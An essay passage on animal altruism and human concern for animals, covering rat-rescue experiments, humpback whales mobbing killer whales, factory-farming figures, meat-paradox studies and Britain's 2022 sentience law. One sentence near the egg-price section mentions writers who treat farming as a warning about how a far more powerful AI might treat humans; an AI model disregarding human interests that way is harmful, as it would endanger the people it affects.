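In *Helping a cagemate in need*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011) put a rat in an arena with its cagemate shut inside a small restrainer. The free rat could let the other out by pushing the door hard enough to tip it over, though nobody had trained it to. Each pair had one session a day for 12 days. If the free rat failed to open the door in time, an experimenter opened it halfway, because in earlier trials some rats that kept failing had given up.

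By the last days, 23 of 30 rats were opening the door regularly, most within minutes. Only 5 of 40 rats in the control groups did so: 1 of 8 whose restrainer held a toy rat, 2 of 20 whose restrainer was empty, and 2 of 12 that had an empty restrainer and a free cagemate behind a perforated screen. So a companion out of reach was not enough to make rats open the door. The rats that learned to open it took about a week. At first they froze when the door fell over, but later they didn't, probably because they had come to expect it.

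Another nine rats faced two restrainers, one with a cagemate inside and one with five chocolate chips. After the first few days, they opened both about equally quickly. *Animal empathy reconsidered* (2026) turns this experiment into a story about a hungry rat who frees her cagemate before going for the chocolate, but the real rats showed no such preference. Free rats ate 3.5 chips on average when they had a cagemate to release, and 4.8 when the other restrainer was empty. The researchers call this sharing, but it is hard to tell whether the free rats left the chips willingly or were just too slow to eat them all.

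### Strangers of a familiar strain

Laboratory rats belong to strains, breeding stocks that each descend from a small group of founders. Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues (2014), in *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, used strains to separate the effects of familiarity and genetic likeness. The free rat was always a male Sprague-Dawley, a white strain. The trapped rat was either another Sprague-Dawley or a Long-Evans, which is black and white. A free rat counted as an opener if it opened the trap's door at least three times, including on two days in a row.

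| Free rat's experience | Trapped rat | Openers |
|---|---|---|
| Lives with the trapped rat | Sprague-Dawley cagemate | 6 of 8 |
| Has lived only with its own strain | Sprague-Dawley stranger | 10 of 12 |
| Has lived only with its own strain | Long-Evans stranger | 4 of 16 |
| Lives with the trapped rat | Long-Evans cagemate | 5 of 7 |
| Once lived with one Long-Evans rat | Long-Evans stranger | 8 of 12 |
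| Grew up in a Long-Evans litter | Sprague-Dawley stranger | 1 of 8 |
| Grew up in a Long-Evans litter | Long-Evans stranger | 5 of 8 |

Rats freed strangers of their own strain as readily as cagemates, even though they met a different stranger every day. Most did not free strangers of another strain, Long-Evans. After living with one Long-Evans rat for about two weeks, they began to free Long-Evans rats, including ones they had never met.

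The fostered rats are the best evidence against genetic likeness as the reason rats help each other. A Sprague-Dawley pup raised by a Long-Evans mother has the same genes as any other Sprague-Dawley. If rats had an inborn preference for their own strain, or judged others by comparing them with themselves, the fostered rats should have freed Sprague-Dawley strangers. Only one did, and it was the only one that had been with another Sprague-Dawley pup after its eyes opened. Most of the others helped the strain they had grown up with.

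Likeness still matters, because a rat that extends help from one Long-Evans companion to other Long-Evans rats must notice that they resemble the companion, though the helper need not resemble any of them. Outside the laboratory, social animals mostly grow up among relatives, so a habit of helping familiar kinds of animal would usually benefit kin even if the helper couldn't recognize genetic relatives.

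The fostered groups were small. The researchers' chi-square test gives a probability of about 4% that a difference as large as theirs would arise by chance, but Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups better, gives about 12%. The fostered rats were also more anxious than the others, though anxiety alone would not explain why they freed one strain and not the other. No comparison group grew up with foster mothers of its own strain. The case for familiarity is stronger across all seven groups together. Results from other laboratories are mixed. *In search of prosociality in rodents* (2024) found seven studies of strain or familiarity, four of which reported a difference.

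Young rats seem not to need familiarity to help another rat. In *Neural activation associated with outgroup helping in adolescent rats*, Breton, Eisner and colleagues (2022) found that six of eight adolescent Sprague-Dawley rats regularly freed Long-Evans strangers, whereas none of 16 adults did. Similarly, the children gave less weight to species than adults did. But only 4 of 13 adolescent rats regularly freed their own cagemates, which is odd if adolescents simply care about more rats than adults do. After the door opened, they mostly play-fought with cagemates and sniffed strangers, so they may have freed the strangers out of curiosity about an unfamiliar kind of rat.

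### Relief or company

A rat that frees a trapped companion usually gains company by doing so. *Female rats release a trapped cagemate* (Blystad, Andersen and Johansen, 2019) reports that researchers still disagree about whether empathy or a desire for social contact explains the behaviour.

In their 2011 study, Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues tried to remove the reward of company by changing the restrainer so that the trapped rat could escape only into a separate arena. Nine rats kept opening the door for about four weeks, even though they could not join the cagemate they freed. In another stage of similar length, the restrainer was empty, and the same rats eventually stopped opening it. Hope of immediate contact can't easily explain this difference. However, all nine had first learned to open the door in sessions that ended with the two rats together, so the experiment does not show that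 a rat would learn to free another without first having had that reward.

*Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?* (2020) reports that after a series of trials with a trapped rat, free rats kept opening the box when it was empty, perhaps out of habit or because they had come to enjoy it. *Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice* (2019) attributes apparent rescues by mice to their interest in the restraining device itself. Blystad and colleagues accounted for such motives by training rats to open the door before any cagemate was inside. These rats opened it sooner and more often for a cagemate than for an empty restrainer, so the cagemate gave them an additional motive, though it could have been a desire for company.

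Company is a less likely motive in some older experiments. *Why help others?* describes work from the 1960s in which rats pressed a bar to help a rat suspended in a harness in another chamber. *The Developmental Origins of the Social Brain* recounts an experiment in which rats that had learned to work a lever for food stopped when it also gave a neighbouring rat an electric shock, though they gained no companion by stopping. They may still have acted for their own comfort, if another rat's distress is unpleasant to see or hear. The 2011 experimenters thought that alarm calls, which occurred in only about 15% of recordings, were too rare to explain the door-opening. Even so, they concluded only that rats act to end distress, "either their own or that of the trapped rat".

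Researchers could test for moral concern by giving the free rat an easy way out of the arena. If it stayed and opened the door for the trapped rat, that would suggest it cared about its companion, because it could have relieved its own distress by leaving.

Brain activity has not settled the matter. Ben-Ami Bartal, Breton and colleagues (2021), in *Neural correlates of ingroup bias for prosociality in rats*, again found that most rats (6 of 8) freed cagemates of their own strain, while none of the 8 tested with strangers of an unfamiliar strain freed them. The researchers then examined 84 brain regions for a marker of recent activity. The anterior insula and anterior cingulate cortex, which in humans respond to other people's pain, were active whichever rat was trapped. The nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, was more active when the trapped rat was a cagemate. It was also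 the only region whose activity rose with the number of times a rat had opened the door.

The researchers infer that rats respond to the distress of unfamiliar rats without being moved to help. That is plausible, but we would also expect activity in the reward system if a rat were looking forward to company, and the researchers say their data can't rule this out. *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Individual Variability in Rat Helping Behavior* (2025) reports two findings that could likewise reflect either sociability or compassion. Pairs in which one rat helped the other interacted more, and a gene for receptors of oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding, was more active in the helpers' nucleus accumbens.

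*Dissociating neural circuits of social and prosocial reward in rat helping behavior* (2026) again used a test that keeps the rats apart after the release. In one group of 56 Long-Evans rats, each tested with a cagemate or with a Sprague-Dawley stranger, 31 became openers. The group was much larger than the nine rats tested in 2011, and the result makes immediate contact less convincing as the whole explanation.

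### Adopting another animal's young

These rats could free only members of their own species, so their bias is closer to prejudice between human groups than to speciesism.

Help across species often takes the form of parental care. The fostering experiment depended on Long-Evans mothers nursing pups of another strain that researchers had slipped into their litters. A broody hen will likewise hatch duck eggs and look after the ducklings. *The Developmental Origins of the Social Brain* suggests how such mistakes could arise. Birds and mammals that responded to their offspring's distress raised more young, so evolution favoured parents in whom a cry or similar signal set off care automatically. Such parents will sometimes respond to the wrong infant. More complex forms of empathy later developed from this automatic response.

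The primatologist Frans de Waal also traces empathy to maternal care. National Geographic's *Empathic rats spring each other from jail* reports his suggestion that this might explain why females seem more empathic than males. All six females in the 2011 experiment became openers, compared with about 70% of the males. But the 2026 study found no difference between the sexes among its 56 rats, so this part of the argument now looks weaker. The parental theory could still be right, since males can inherit the same responses.

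The ducklings benefit, but the hen may mistake them for chicks. If so, she isn't knowingly caring about another kind, whereas people who keep dogs know that dogs aren't children.

### Humpbacks and killer whales

Adult humpback whales sometimes interfere when killer whales attack other animals. *Humpback whales interfering when mammal-eating killer whales attack other species* (Pitman, Deecke and colleagues, 2016) covers 115 interactions between the two species, which at least 54 observers recorded between 1951 and 2012. In 56 of these, killer whales were attacking or eating prey, and observers could tell whether it was a humpback. Only six of the victims were. The others included 27 sea lions, five grey whales and two ocean sunfish.

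In at least 31 of the 56 cases, the humpbacks mobbed the killer whales, chasing them, bellowing, or slapping and slashing with their flippers and tails. Some had come several kilometres. Humpbacks stayed for more than seven hours at the killing of one grey whale calf. They rarely saved the victim. Of the 44 animals of other species whose fate was known, 36 died.

Witnesses did not always agree about what the whales were doing. Pitman watched a video of one attack on a sea lion and concluded that the humpbacks were swatting only when killer whales came close, but four of his co-authors who watched it thought the humpbacks were trying to hit the sea lion.

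Self-interest could explain much of this behaviour. Killer whales rarely threaten a healthy adult humpback, which has flippers up to five metres long, but they kill calves. They hunt mammals quietly and often become noisy once an attack begins. Pitman and colleagues think that humpbacks hear these calls and approach before they know what the victim is. If one attack in nine is on a humpback, as in these records, answering every call brings a net benefit when the average benefit of defending a humpback is more than nine times the average loss from making a trip. The benefit could come from saving relatives or from other humpbacks helping in return.

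This explains why a humpback sets out, but not why it keeps harassing the killer whales after finding that their prey is a sea lion. The researchers could not rule out altruism between species, though they add that it might be unintentional. Biologists often call an act altruistic if it helps another animal and leaves the helper worse off, whatever the motive. The humpbacks also seem to have treated victims differently. They always acted aggressively when the victim was another humpback, but when it was from another species, some moved away or stayed at the edge as if curious.

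We can't tell from the records how common such interference is. Whale watchers are more likely to report a dramatic confrontation than a humpback that hears an attack and keeps feeding. When other researchers played killer whale calls to eight humpbacks in the eastern Atlantic, the whales tended to avoid the sound.

### How far animals help outsiders

Helpful behaviour is weak evidence of feeling, because animals with very different minds can behave alike. *O Sister, Where Art Thou?* (2021), a review of rescue among ants, notes that rats dig at and bite a restrainer much as ants do to whatever traps a nestmate. It also finds that rescue in other animals mostly helps members of the rescuer's own group. Rats also seem to respond to another's distress and can learn a new way to end it, which is stronger evidence of feeling than digging and biting.

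Rats are therefore a reasonable candidate for concern that reaches strangers, and they learn which rats belong to their group. They are some evidence against the claim that humans are the only known kind minds, though a sceptic can still say that the rats want company or relief from their own distress. There is much less evidence of animals knowingly showing concern for other species. A hen may not know that she is raising ducklings, and a humpback risks little by chasing killer whales away from a seal. Neither case shows an animal making a large sacrifice for one it recognises as an outsider from another species.

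## Farmed animals and the people who eat them

People can know much more about the animals they affect than a humpback knows about a seal. They can find out how a farmer keeps pigs and what a pig can feel, and then decide whether to give something up to spare one. Anyone who can afford to choose what to eat makes this decision several times a week, mostly without noticing.

### How many animals, and how they live

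Farms and slaughterhouses killed 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which draws on data from the United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). That is nearly eleven animals for every person alive. The total grew by about 1.85% in a year, roughly twice as fast as the human population. Most of the animals were chickens. Ducks came second at 4.2 billion, more than sheep, pigs and cows combined. These figures leave out animals that die before slaughter from disease or accidents, as Our World in Data's *Animal Welfare* explains.

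The FAO records fish by weight, so researchers have to estimate how many there are from the typical size of each species. *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually* (Mood, Lara and colleagues, 2023) puts the number of farmed fish killed in 2019 at 124 billion, with a range of 78 to 171 billion. That is about nine times as many as in 1990. Fishing boats kill far more, an estimated average of 1.1 to 2.2 trillion fish a year between 2000 and 2019, according to *Estimating global numbers of fishes caught from the wild annually* (Mood and Brooke, 2024).

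Estimates of how many animals live in factory farms are rough. The Sentience Institute, an American research group, puts the share at 74% of farmed land animals and virtually all farmed fish, but says the land figure relies heavily on a source whose method is unclear. Its estimate for the United States, which uses the national farm census and an official definition of large confined herds, is 99% of farmed animals overall, including 98.6% of pigs and 74.9% of cows. In *How many animals are factory farmed*, Our World in Data also considers three-quarters a reasonable global figure for land animals, because it expects the share in the rest of the world to be somewhat lower than in the United States. Castrating piglets and cutting off their tails without anaesthetic is common, according to Our World in Data's *Every second, 10 cows, 47 pigs, and 2,400 chickens are slaughtered*.

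A person can eat meat and still care about animals. They may think it acceptable to kill an animal that has had a good life, and care a great deal about whether it had one. Factory farming is a better test of concern, because few people defend the way the animals live.

### What people say and how they vote

*Eight factory farming facts you need to know*, a page by the advocacy group The Humane League, reports that 77% of Americans are concerned about the welfare of farmed animals. People can say this in a poll without changing what they do, and even questions about policy can get answers that people would not act on. In a 2017 poll, 47% of American adults agreed with a ban on slaughterhouses. Agricultural economists at Oklahoma State University found this hard to believe, asked the question again and got much the same result. Nearly all of those people must have eaten meat, so many of them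 were probably expressing dislike of slaughterhouses and had not thought about where their meat would come from.

Referendums are more serious, since the result becomes law.

| Vote | What the measure required | Voted yes |
|---|---|---|
| California, Proposition 12 (2018) | More space for laying hens, breeding pigs and veal calves, including those in other states that supply California | 63% |
| Switzerland, initiative against factory farming (2022) | Organic standards or better for all farm animals within 25 years, and for imported animal products | 37% |
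| Denver, ban on slaughterhouses (2024) | Closure of the city's one slaughterhouse, which employed about 160 people | 36% |

According to the official voter guide, Proposition 12 would probably raise the price of eggs, pork and veal. Californians approved it anyway, but it did not require them to give up any food. The Swiss proposal went further and would have affected nearly all meat, milk and eggs. Its opponents warned of higher prices, though the government also argued that Swiss rules were already strict and that the import standards would conflict with trade agreements. In Denver, the campaign against the ban had much more money, and voters could reasonably doubt that the ban would help any animals, since shops could have bought lamb from elsewhere.

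Two other votes in California in 2024 show a sharper contrast. Voters in Berkeley, which had no factory farms, approved a ban on them by a wide margin. In Sonoma County, which has dairy and poultry farms, about 85% voted against phasing out the large ones. The two places differ in other ways, such as Berkeley's famous activism, but the results are what one would expect if people's support for animals depends on who bears the economic cost.

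A voter can also express concern for hens without much affecting the price of her own eggs, because one ballot almost never decides a referendum. In 2008, 63% of California voters supported an earlier law against cages, although cage-free eggs were a small part of the market and anyone could have bought them. Economists call this difference between how people vote and what they buy the vote-buy gap. It need not reflect hypocrisy, since a shopper who pays extra on her own changes very little, while a law that makes everyone pay changes the lives of millions of hens. Still, a person with strong concern for hens would both vote for the law and buy cage-free eggs.

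The law in 2026 reflects this limited support. The European Union has banned the barest cages for hens since 2012 but still allows larger ones, as well as crates that confine sows around the time they give birth. After 1.4 million people signed a petition against cages, the European Commission promised in 2021 to propose a phase-out by the end of 2023. It missed that deadline, though in December 2023 it proposed new rules on breeding and selling dogs and cats. The Humane League notes that no federal welfare law in the United States protects animals while they are on factory farms. The federal law on humane slaughter excludes poultry, which make up most of the animals killed. Some states have banned cages or crates. The Supreme Court upheld California's Proposition 12 in 2023, and pork producers have since asked Congress to override it.

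### Eating a cow and thinking about it

Psychologists call the combination of caring about animals and eating them the meat paradox. One explanation is that people feel uncomfortable when their conduct conflicts with their beliefs (cognitive dissonance) and relieve the discomfort by adjusting their beliefs. On this account, meat eaters think little of a cow's mind because they eat cows, rather than the reverse.

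In *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*, Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010) gave people either dried beef or dried nuts to eat and then asked them about animals. Those who had eaten beef felt less obliged to show concern for animals in general and gave a cow lower moral status. The Association for Psychological Science's *From Our Pets to Our Plates* reports that they also rated the cow as less capable of suffering. However, the experimenters found only an indirect effect on whether people attributed to the cow the mental states needed for suffering, meaning that the effect was statistically traced through another answer that eating beef had changed.

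*Don't Mind Meat?* (Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues, 2012) followed this with three studies of Australian students. In the first, 63 meat eaters rated 32 animals, from gorillas to houseflies, on ten mental capacities such as pain, fear, memory and planning. The higher they rated an animal's mental capacities, the less willing they were to eat it (a correlation of −0.42) and the more wrong they thought eating it would be (0.80).

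In the second study, 66 meat eaters read about a cow and a sheep. One was going to another paddock to eat grass, and the other to an abattoir, where workers would kill and butcher it for supermarkets. Participants rated the grazing animal's mind at 4.30 on a seven-point scale and the mind of the animal going to slaughter at 4.08.

The third study came closest to a real meal. Students rated the mind of a cow or a sheep, did an unrelated task for 20 minutes, and then wrote an essay about how the other animal's meat, beef or lamb, gets from the farm to the supermarket. While they wrote, half expected to taste that meat afterwards and half expected to taste apples. A bowl of apples and a plate of roast meat with rosemary and garlic stood on the table. The experimenter then went to fetch cutlery and asked them to rate the mind of the animal they had just written about while they waited. Eight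 of the 128 students had dropped out because they did not want to eat meat.

| Average rating of the animal's mind (1 to 7) | Before | Just before tasting |
|---|---|---|
| Expected to taste meat | 4.31 | 4.03 |
| Expected to taste apples | 4.40 | 4.38 |

Both groups had thought about slaughter, but only the students about to eat the animal lowered their opinion of its mind. Students who lowered it more tended to feel less bad, but this link was weak, and the two groups did not differ reliably in mood.

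*Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food* (Jacobs, Wang and colleagues, 2024) repeated the first two studies with 959 American meat eaters, following a preregistered plan. Both results held up. The correlation between an animal's perceived mind and people's willingness to eat it was −0.45, and the description of the abattoir lowered mind ratings from 4.81 to 4.66, an effect about three-quarters the size of the original. The replication did not include the third study, which is the most informative and also answers a doubt about the second. In both versions of the second study, participants always read about the grazing animal first, so ratings might have fallen because people were rating an animal for the second time. In the third study, the students who expected apples also rated two animals, and their ratings did not fall.

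The correlation comes from comparing animals, and shows that people find it more acceptable to eat prawns than gorillas. Jacobs and colleagues also compared people, and found that those who saw more mind in animals overall were somewhat more inclined to think eating them wrong (0.24), but hardly less willing to eat them (−0.06). Even the correlation across animals depends on which ones researchers choose, since an earlier study of mostly mammals and birds found no link between perceived mind and edibility.

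### Whether guilt is the reason

If people downgrade animals to protect their self-image, those who feel secure about themselves should have less need to. In *The 'me' in meat*, Leach, Sutton and colleagues (2021) asked some British meat eaters to write about a time when they had acted on a value important to them, an exercise meant to make people less defensive. Others wrote about a value that mattered to somebody else. In two experiments with 244 and 247 people, those who wrote about their own values judged eating meat slightly more wrong, by about 0.4 points out of seven. A larger, preregistered experiment with 719 people did not replicate the effect. The exercise did not change what people thought about animals' minds in any of the three experiments.

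This failure does not undo the earlier findings, but it leaves their explanation uncertain. Leach and colleagues point out that someone who has just eaten beef might infer from that choice that she can't care much about cows, without feeling any guilt. Likewise, people who read about butchery may play down an animal's mind because they dislike the thought of harm, whoever causes it. This second explanation fits the paddock study well, but it fits the roast meat finding less well because both groups there had thought about slaughter.

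Tan, Bastian and Smillie's *Meating of the Minds* offers some evidence that an appetite for meat may give people a motive to deny animals' minds. In two studies of 355 and 251 people, those more committed to eating meat denied animals' minds more strongly when reminded that meat involves suffering. So did people who were less able to manage their emotions.

Whatever its cause, the denial is small. The students waiting for their roast lamb rated the animal's mind only 0.28 points lower than before, still about the middle of the scale. Most people seem able to accept that a sheep feels pain and still eat it, since such a small change in belief can't be what makes billions of meals possible.

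### News of a clever pig

Piazza and Loughnan (2016), in *When meat gets personal, animals' minds matter less*, proposed that meat eaters can accept that an animal is intelligent but give that fact no weight. They first tested whether intelligence matters to people who have no personal stake. They told 59 Americans about trablans, imaginary animals on another planet, and asked whether scientists there should hunt them to extend their food supplies. Of those who read that trablans could use tools and solve problems, 93.5% voted against hunting, compared with 60.7% of those who read that trablans were stupid.

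The second study had 143 British participants, after the researchers excluded people who ate no pork or left questions blank. Each participant read about pigs, trablans or tapirs, which people eat in parts of Asia and South America. The text described the animal as either more or less intelligent than a dog, using the same wording for all three animals. Participants then read how farmers mistreat the animal, and said how wrong it was to eat it and how bad and guilty they felt. The third study had 117 participants and covered only pigs. Half gave their own reactions to the same kind of information, and half predicted the reactions of John, a dog owner whose favourite food is bacon.

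| Average moral standing (0 to 100) | Described as dull | Described as clever | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 43.7 | 52.7 | 9.0 |
| Tapirs | 62.2 | 78.3 | 16.1 |
| Trablans | 54.4 | 77.2 | 22.8 |
| Pigs, own reaction (third study) | 33.5 | 42.9 | 9.5 |
| Pigs, John's reaction (third study) | 29.3 | 59.6 | 30.3 |

People gave all three animals higher moral standing when told the animals were intelligent, though the increase was smallest for pigs. Piazza and Loughnan conclude that this information mattered for tapirs and trablans but not for pigs, because only the first two increases were statistically significant. That doesn't follow, because the increase for pigs would have to be reliably smaller than the others, and their own test found no such difference (p = 0.319). With about two dozen people in each group, the study was too small to show whether the increases differed.

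The third study did find a reliable difference (p = 0.018), as did combined data from two earlier surveys. But the difference is between what people felt and what they expected John to feel. They may have overestimated how much a paragraph about pigs would move him, as people often overestimate the effect of a message on others. Nobody made the same comparison for tapirs, so we cannot know whether the difference is specific to animals that people eat.

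The difference between the animals is the firmer result. Participants who believed that pigs and tapirs were equally intelligent still rated pigs about 26 points lower, so perceived intelligence can't explain the gap. Some of the gap comes from the questions, since people are bound to feel less guilty about a food they eat every week than about one they have never tasted, but familiarity is also what makes an everyday habit seem innocent.

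### Pigs and dogs

Pigs match dogs on many tests of intelligence and, according to Piazza and Loughnan, "sometimes exceed" them. Both are about equally related to humans, and neither can threaten us. Many Westerners who protested a Chinese city's dog meat festival in 2015 continued to eat pork.

Whether pigs are exactly as clever as dogs matters little here. Live Science's *Are Pigs as Smart as Dogs, and Does It Really Matter?* says that many meat eaters do care how intelligent their food is. If they cared consistently, learning that pigs are clever would change what they eat. In an unpublished survey of 120 people that Piazza and Loughnan describe, those more committed to meat were less interested in reading about the minds of pigs (a correlation of −0.28), but no less interested in reading about the minds of dogs (−0.01). They may have suspected what they would learn about pigs and preferred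 not to know it.

If familiarity increases concern for animals, it seems to do so only in certain relationships. It explained the behavior of Ben-Ami Bartal's rats, and it is an obvious explanation for why people treat dogs better than pigs. But a pig farmer works with pigs every day, may know them better than most owners know their dogs, and still sends them to slaughter. Bastian and colleagues suggest that people who work with livestock may come to see the animals as relatively mindless, though they did not test any such people. The relationships also differ in other ways. Owners name their dogs, let them sleep in the house and have their company for ten years, while large farms number their pigs and raise them for slaughter at about six months.

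Reciprocity also separates the dog from the pig, but not in the sense that mattered to Hume. A dog can't force its owner to do anything, and an owner who tires of it can take it to a shelter. But the dog offers affection, which it can give only while alive, so the owner's interests happen to agree with the dog's on the most important point, that it should stay alive. Someone who likes bacon has interests opposed to the pig's on that point, because producing bacon requires killing the pig.

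This makes people's love of dogs weaker evidence of concern for animals than it appears, though much of that love is real. To learn how much weight people give to an animal's interests, one has to look at how they treat the animals they want to use.

### If meat without slaughter cost the same

Defenders of human nature answer that the concern is real, as the votes and the discomfort show, and that people act against it only because meat is cheap, tasty and everywhere. They predict that people offered the same meal at the same price without the slaughter will take it. The trablan finding fits this view, since most participants spared even the stupid trablans when the scientists had enough other food.

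Sales of plant-based meat partly test whether people will switch from farmed meat, and the results so far are discouraging. Sales of plant-based burgers grew fast for a few years, but in America they began to fall after 2021, and the burgers account for only around one per cent of meat spending. They usually cost more than beef, so sales alone can't separate the effect of price from that of taste. Ellen Van Loo, Vincenzina Caputo and Jayson Lusk (2020) controlled for price in a survey that asked American consumers to choose between kinds of burger. When all were the same price, 72% of those who chose a product chose farmed beef, 23% chose one of two plant-based burgers, and 5% chose beef grown from cells in a laboratory. They calculated that farmed beef would keep most of the market even if the alternatives cost half as much.

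Even when the prices are equal, however, a person who expects a pea-protein burger to taste worse gives up some pleasure by choosing it, and may also worry about additives or have to learn a new recipe. The hopeful view concerns a product that nobody could tell from meat, and no shop sells one at the same price as meat. Still, the survey shows that for about three-quarters of these consumers, an expected difference in taste or a doubt about an unfamiliar food was enough to outweigh whatever concern they had for the cow's interests.

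Meat grown from cells could come closest to conventional meat, since it is animal tissue. American regulators cleared the first products in 2023. Florida and Alabama banned their sale the next year, when hardly anyone could buy them, and other states followed. Politicians there spoke of protecting ranchers. Livelihoods and a sense of tradition would therefore remain obstacles even if the price came down.

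South Korea's experience with dog meat is more encouraging. Families increasingly kept dogs as pets, fewer people ate them, and in January 2024 parliament voted to end the trade by 2027. Concern for dogs surely helped, but the law passed once most voters had nothing to lose by it, and it did not cover pigs or chickens. If people usually give up a product before they ban it, a good substitute would reveal the concern they already have for animals and also let them consider arguments that they now have a reason to avoid. They could then pass laws against the few who still wanted the old product.

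### What a hen's freedom is worth

The price of eggs gives an idea of how strong concern for farmed animals is at present. Suppose cage-free eggs cost a dollar a dozen more than eggs from caged hens. A hen lays about 300 eggs a year, or 25 dozen, so a customer can keep one hen out of a cage by paying an extra 25 dollars a year for its eggs, or about seven cents a day. Someone who knows about the cages, can spare the money, believes the label and still buys the cheaper eggs values the hen's freedom at less than seven cents a day.

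Each of those conditions matters. Many shoppers never think about hens, and for a poor family 25 dollars may buy a week's vegetables. People also accept paying a little more for animals' sake more readily than they choose to. Campaigners have had success pressing supermarkets and restaurant chains, instead of shoppers, to commit to cage-free eggs, and customers have mostly kept buying.

Such weak concern is still concern, and it does some good. It gets hens out of cages when the cost is a few cents and everyone shares it. It fails when people prefer the taste of meat, want to keep a familiar recipe or want to protect a local employer, though these interests are modest compared with an animal's whole life. In the earlier harvest example, Anna gave Ben grain only when she had plenty, but she gave his good a quarter of the weight she gave her own. Most people's choices imply that they give a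 chicken's good much less weight than that, which is why some writers take farming as a warning about how a far more powerful AI might treat humans. The animals that do better under such weak concern are those that nobody nearby wants to eat, like dogs in Europe or tapirs in Britain.

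## Lobsters, octopuses and apes in law

British law has recognised octopuses, crabs and lobsters as sentient since 2022, even though people eat them and they look nothing like humans. In June of that year, New York's highest court refused to treat an elephant as a legal person, although nobody in the case disputed that elephants are intelligent. Likeness to humans alone doesn't explain these outcomes, since it would have favoured the elephant over the lobster. The British law required almost nothing of people who catch or cook lobsters, while a ruling for the elephant might have threatened zoos, farms and laboratories.

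### Evidence that a crab can feel

In 1993 the British government extended its rules on animal experiments to the common octopus, the first invertebrate they covered. The chairman of its advisory committee thought the evidence too weak to show with any certainty that octopuses suffer, but wanted to give them the benefit of the doubt. Since 2012 the rules have covered all cephalopods, the group of molluscs that includes octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. The rules still exclude decapod crustaceans, such as crabs, lobsters and prawns.

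In 2020 Defra, the British department for the environment, food and rural affairs, commissioned a team led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch to review the evidence of sentience in both groups. *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (Birch, Burn and colleagues, 2021) drew on more than 300 studies. People can report their pain, and other mammals have a layered outer brain much like the one most closely linked to experience in humans. That comparison doesn't work for crabs, whose ancestors separated from ours over 500 million years ago. This doesn't show that crabs feel nothing, since organs built differently can do the same job. Octopuses, for example, see with eyes built differently from ours.

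The team therefore looked for signs that could appear in many kinds of body but that a reflex alone could not produce. A person who touches a hot stove starts to pull away before feeling any pain, so a crab that pulls away from heat may feel nothing. The team chose eight criteria, four about the nervous system and four about behaviour, and graded its confidence that each group of animals met each one.

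| Criterion | Octopuses | True crabs | Lobsters and crayfish | Penaeid shrimps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Receptors for harmful stimuli | Very high | High | High | High |
| 2. Brain regions that combine information from several senses | Very high | Very high | Very high | Low |
| 3. Nerve pathways from those receptors to those regions | High | Low | Low | Low |
| 4. Painkillers or the animal's own nerve chemicals change its response to harm | High | Very high | Very high | Medium |
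| 5. Weighs a threat against a possible reward | Medium | Low | Low | Low |
| 6. Tends or guards the injured part of its body | Very high | Very high | Low | Low |
| 7. Learns to link harm with a neutral signal, or learns new ways to avoid it | Very high | High | Medium | Low |
| 8. Seeks out a painkiller when injured | High | Very low | Very low | Very low |
| Criteria met with high or very high confidence | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

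A low confidence grade means only that the evidence is thin, not that the animal probably fails the criterion. Meeting seven criteria with at least high confidence counts as very strong evidence of sentience, meeting five as strong evidence, and meeting three as substantial evidence.

True crabs, which include shore crabs but not hermit crabs, meet five of the criteria. They have the receptors and the brain regions, and drugs change how they respond to harm. They also attend to the injured part of the body, which suggests that they register where the injury is. They can learn to avoid harm too. In an experiment by Barry Magee and Robert Elwood (2013), shore crabs could hide from bright light in either of two dark shelters, one of which gave them an electric shock. Within a few trials they began to choose the other shelter. The evidence is weaker on whether crabs weigh risks against rewards,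 and very poor on whether injured crabs seek relief. Injured octopuses do seem to seek relief. Robyn Crook (2021) injected octopuses with acid and found that they came to prefer a chamber where they had received a local anaesthetic.

Counting criteria has drawbacks. Nicola Clayton, a Cambridge psychologist who wrote the foreword to Birch and colleagues' report, points out that some criteria are more convincing than others, and asks whether animals that meet one of the two painkiller criteria tend to meet the other. The three criteria that lobsters meet all concern the nervous system, not behaviour. The scores also depend on how much scientists have studied an animal. Hardly anyone has studied penaeid shrimps, though they include most farmed prawns.

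The reviewers nevertheless recommended that the law treat every cephalopod and decapod as sentient. They argued that the law already generalises this way for vertebrates, from laboratory rats to species that nobody has tested. That is reasonable, but it doesn't settle which other animals the law should include. Defra had chosen these two groups because people were already arguing about them. Matilda Gibbons, Birch and others applied the same criteria to insects in 2022 and found that adult cockroaches and flies met six, one more than true crabs, but British law does not recognise insects as sentient.

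### What the 2022 Act requires

European Union law had required governments to pay full regard to the welfare of animals as "sentient beings", and Britain needed a replacement after it left the EU. The government's bill at first covered only vertebrates. The House of Lords added cephalopods and decapods in December 2021, weeks after the review appeared. The UK Government's *Lobsters, octopus and crabs recognised as sentient beings*, which announced the change, also assured the trade that it would have no direct impact on shellfish catching or restaurant kitchens.

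The *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022* sets up an Animal Sentience Committee, which may examine any UK government policy. The committee reports on whether ministers have had "all due regard" to how the policy might harm animals' welfare. A minister must reply to Parliament within three months, excluding its longer breaks. The committee's recommendations must respect religious rites, cultural traditions and regional heritage. Ministers can add other invertebrates to the Act if both Houses approve. Jowitt (2022), in *Some Thoughts on the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022*, finds the Act's name misleading because it covers a fixed list of animals, not every sentient one.

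Due regard is a duty to consider animal welfare, and Defra's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022) make clear that welfare need not take precedence over anything else. A minister who received a critical report on prawn farming could reply that jobs matter more and still comply fully with the Act. The Act creates no offences, so anything a fisherman or cook could lawfully do to a lobster before the Act passed remained lawful afterwards. The UK Government's *Government response to Animal Sentience Committee* (2026) is a recent example of the procedure. The committee had examined a law on glue traps for rats and mice, and the government thanked it for confirming that ministers had given welfare proper regard.

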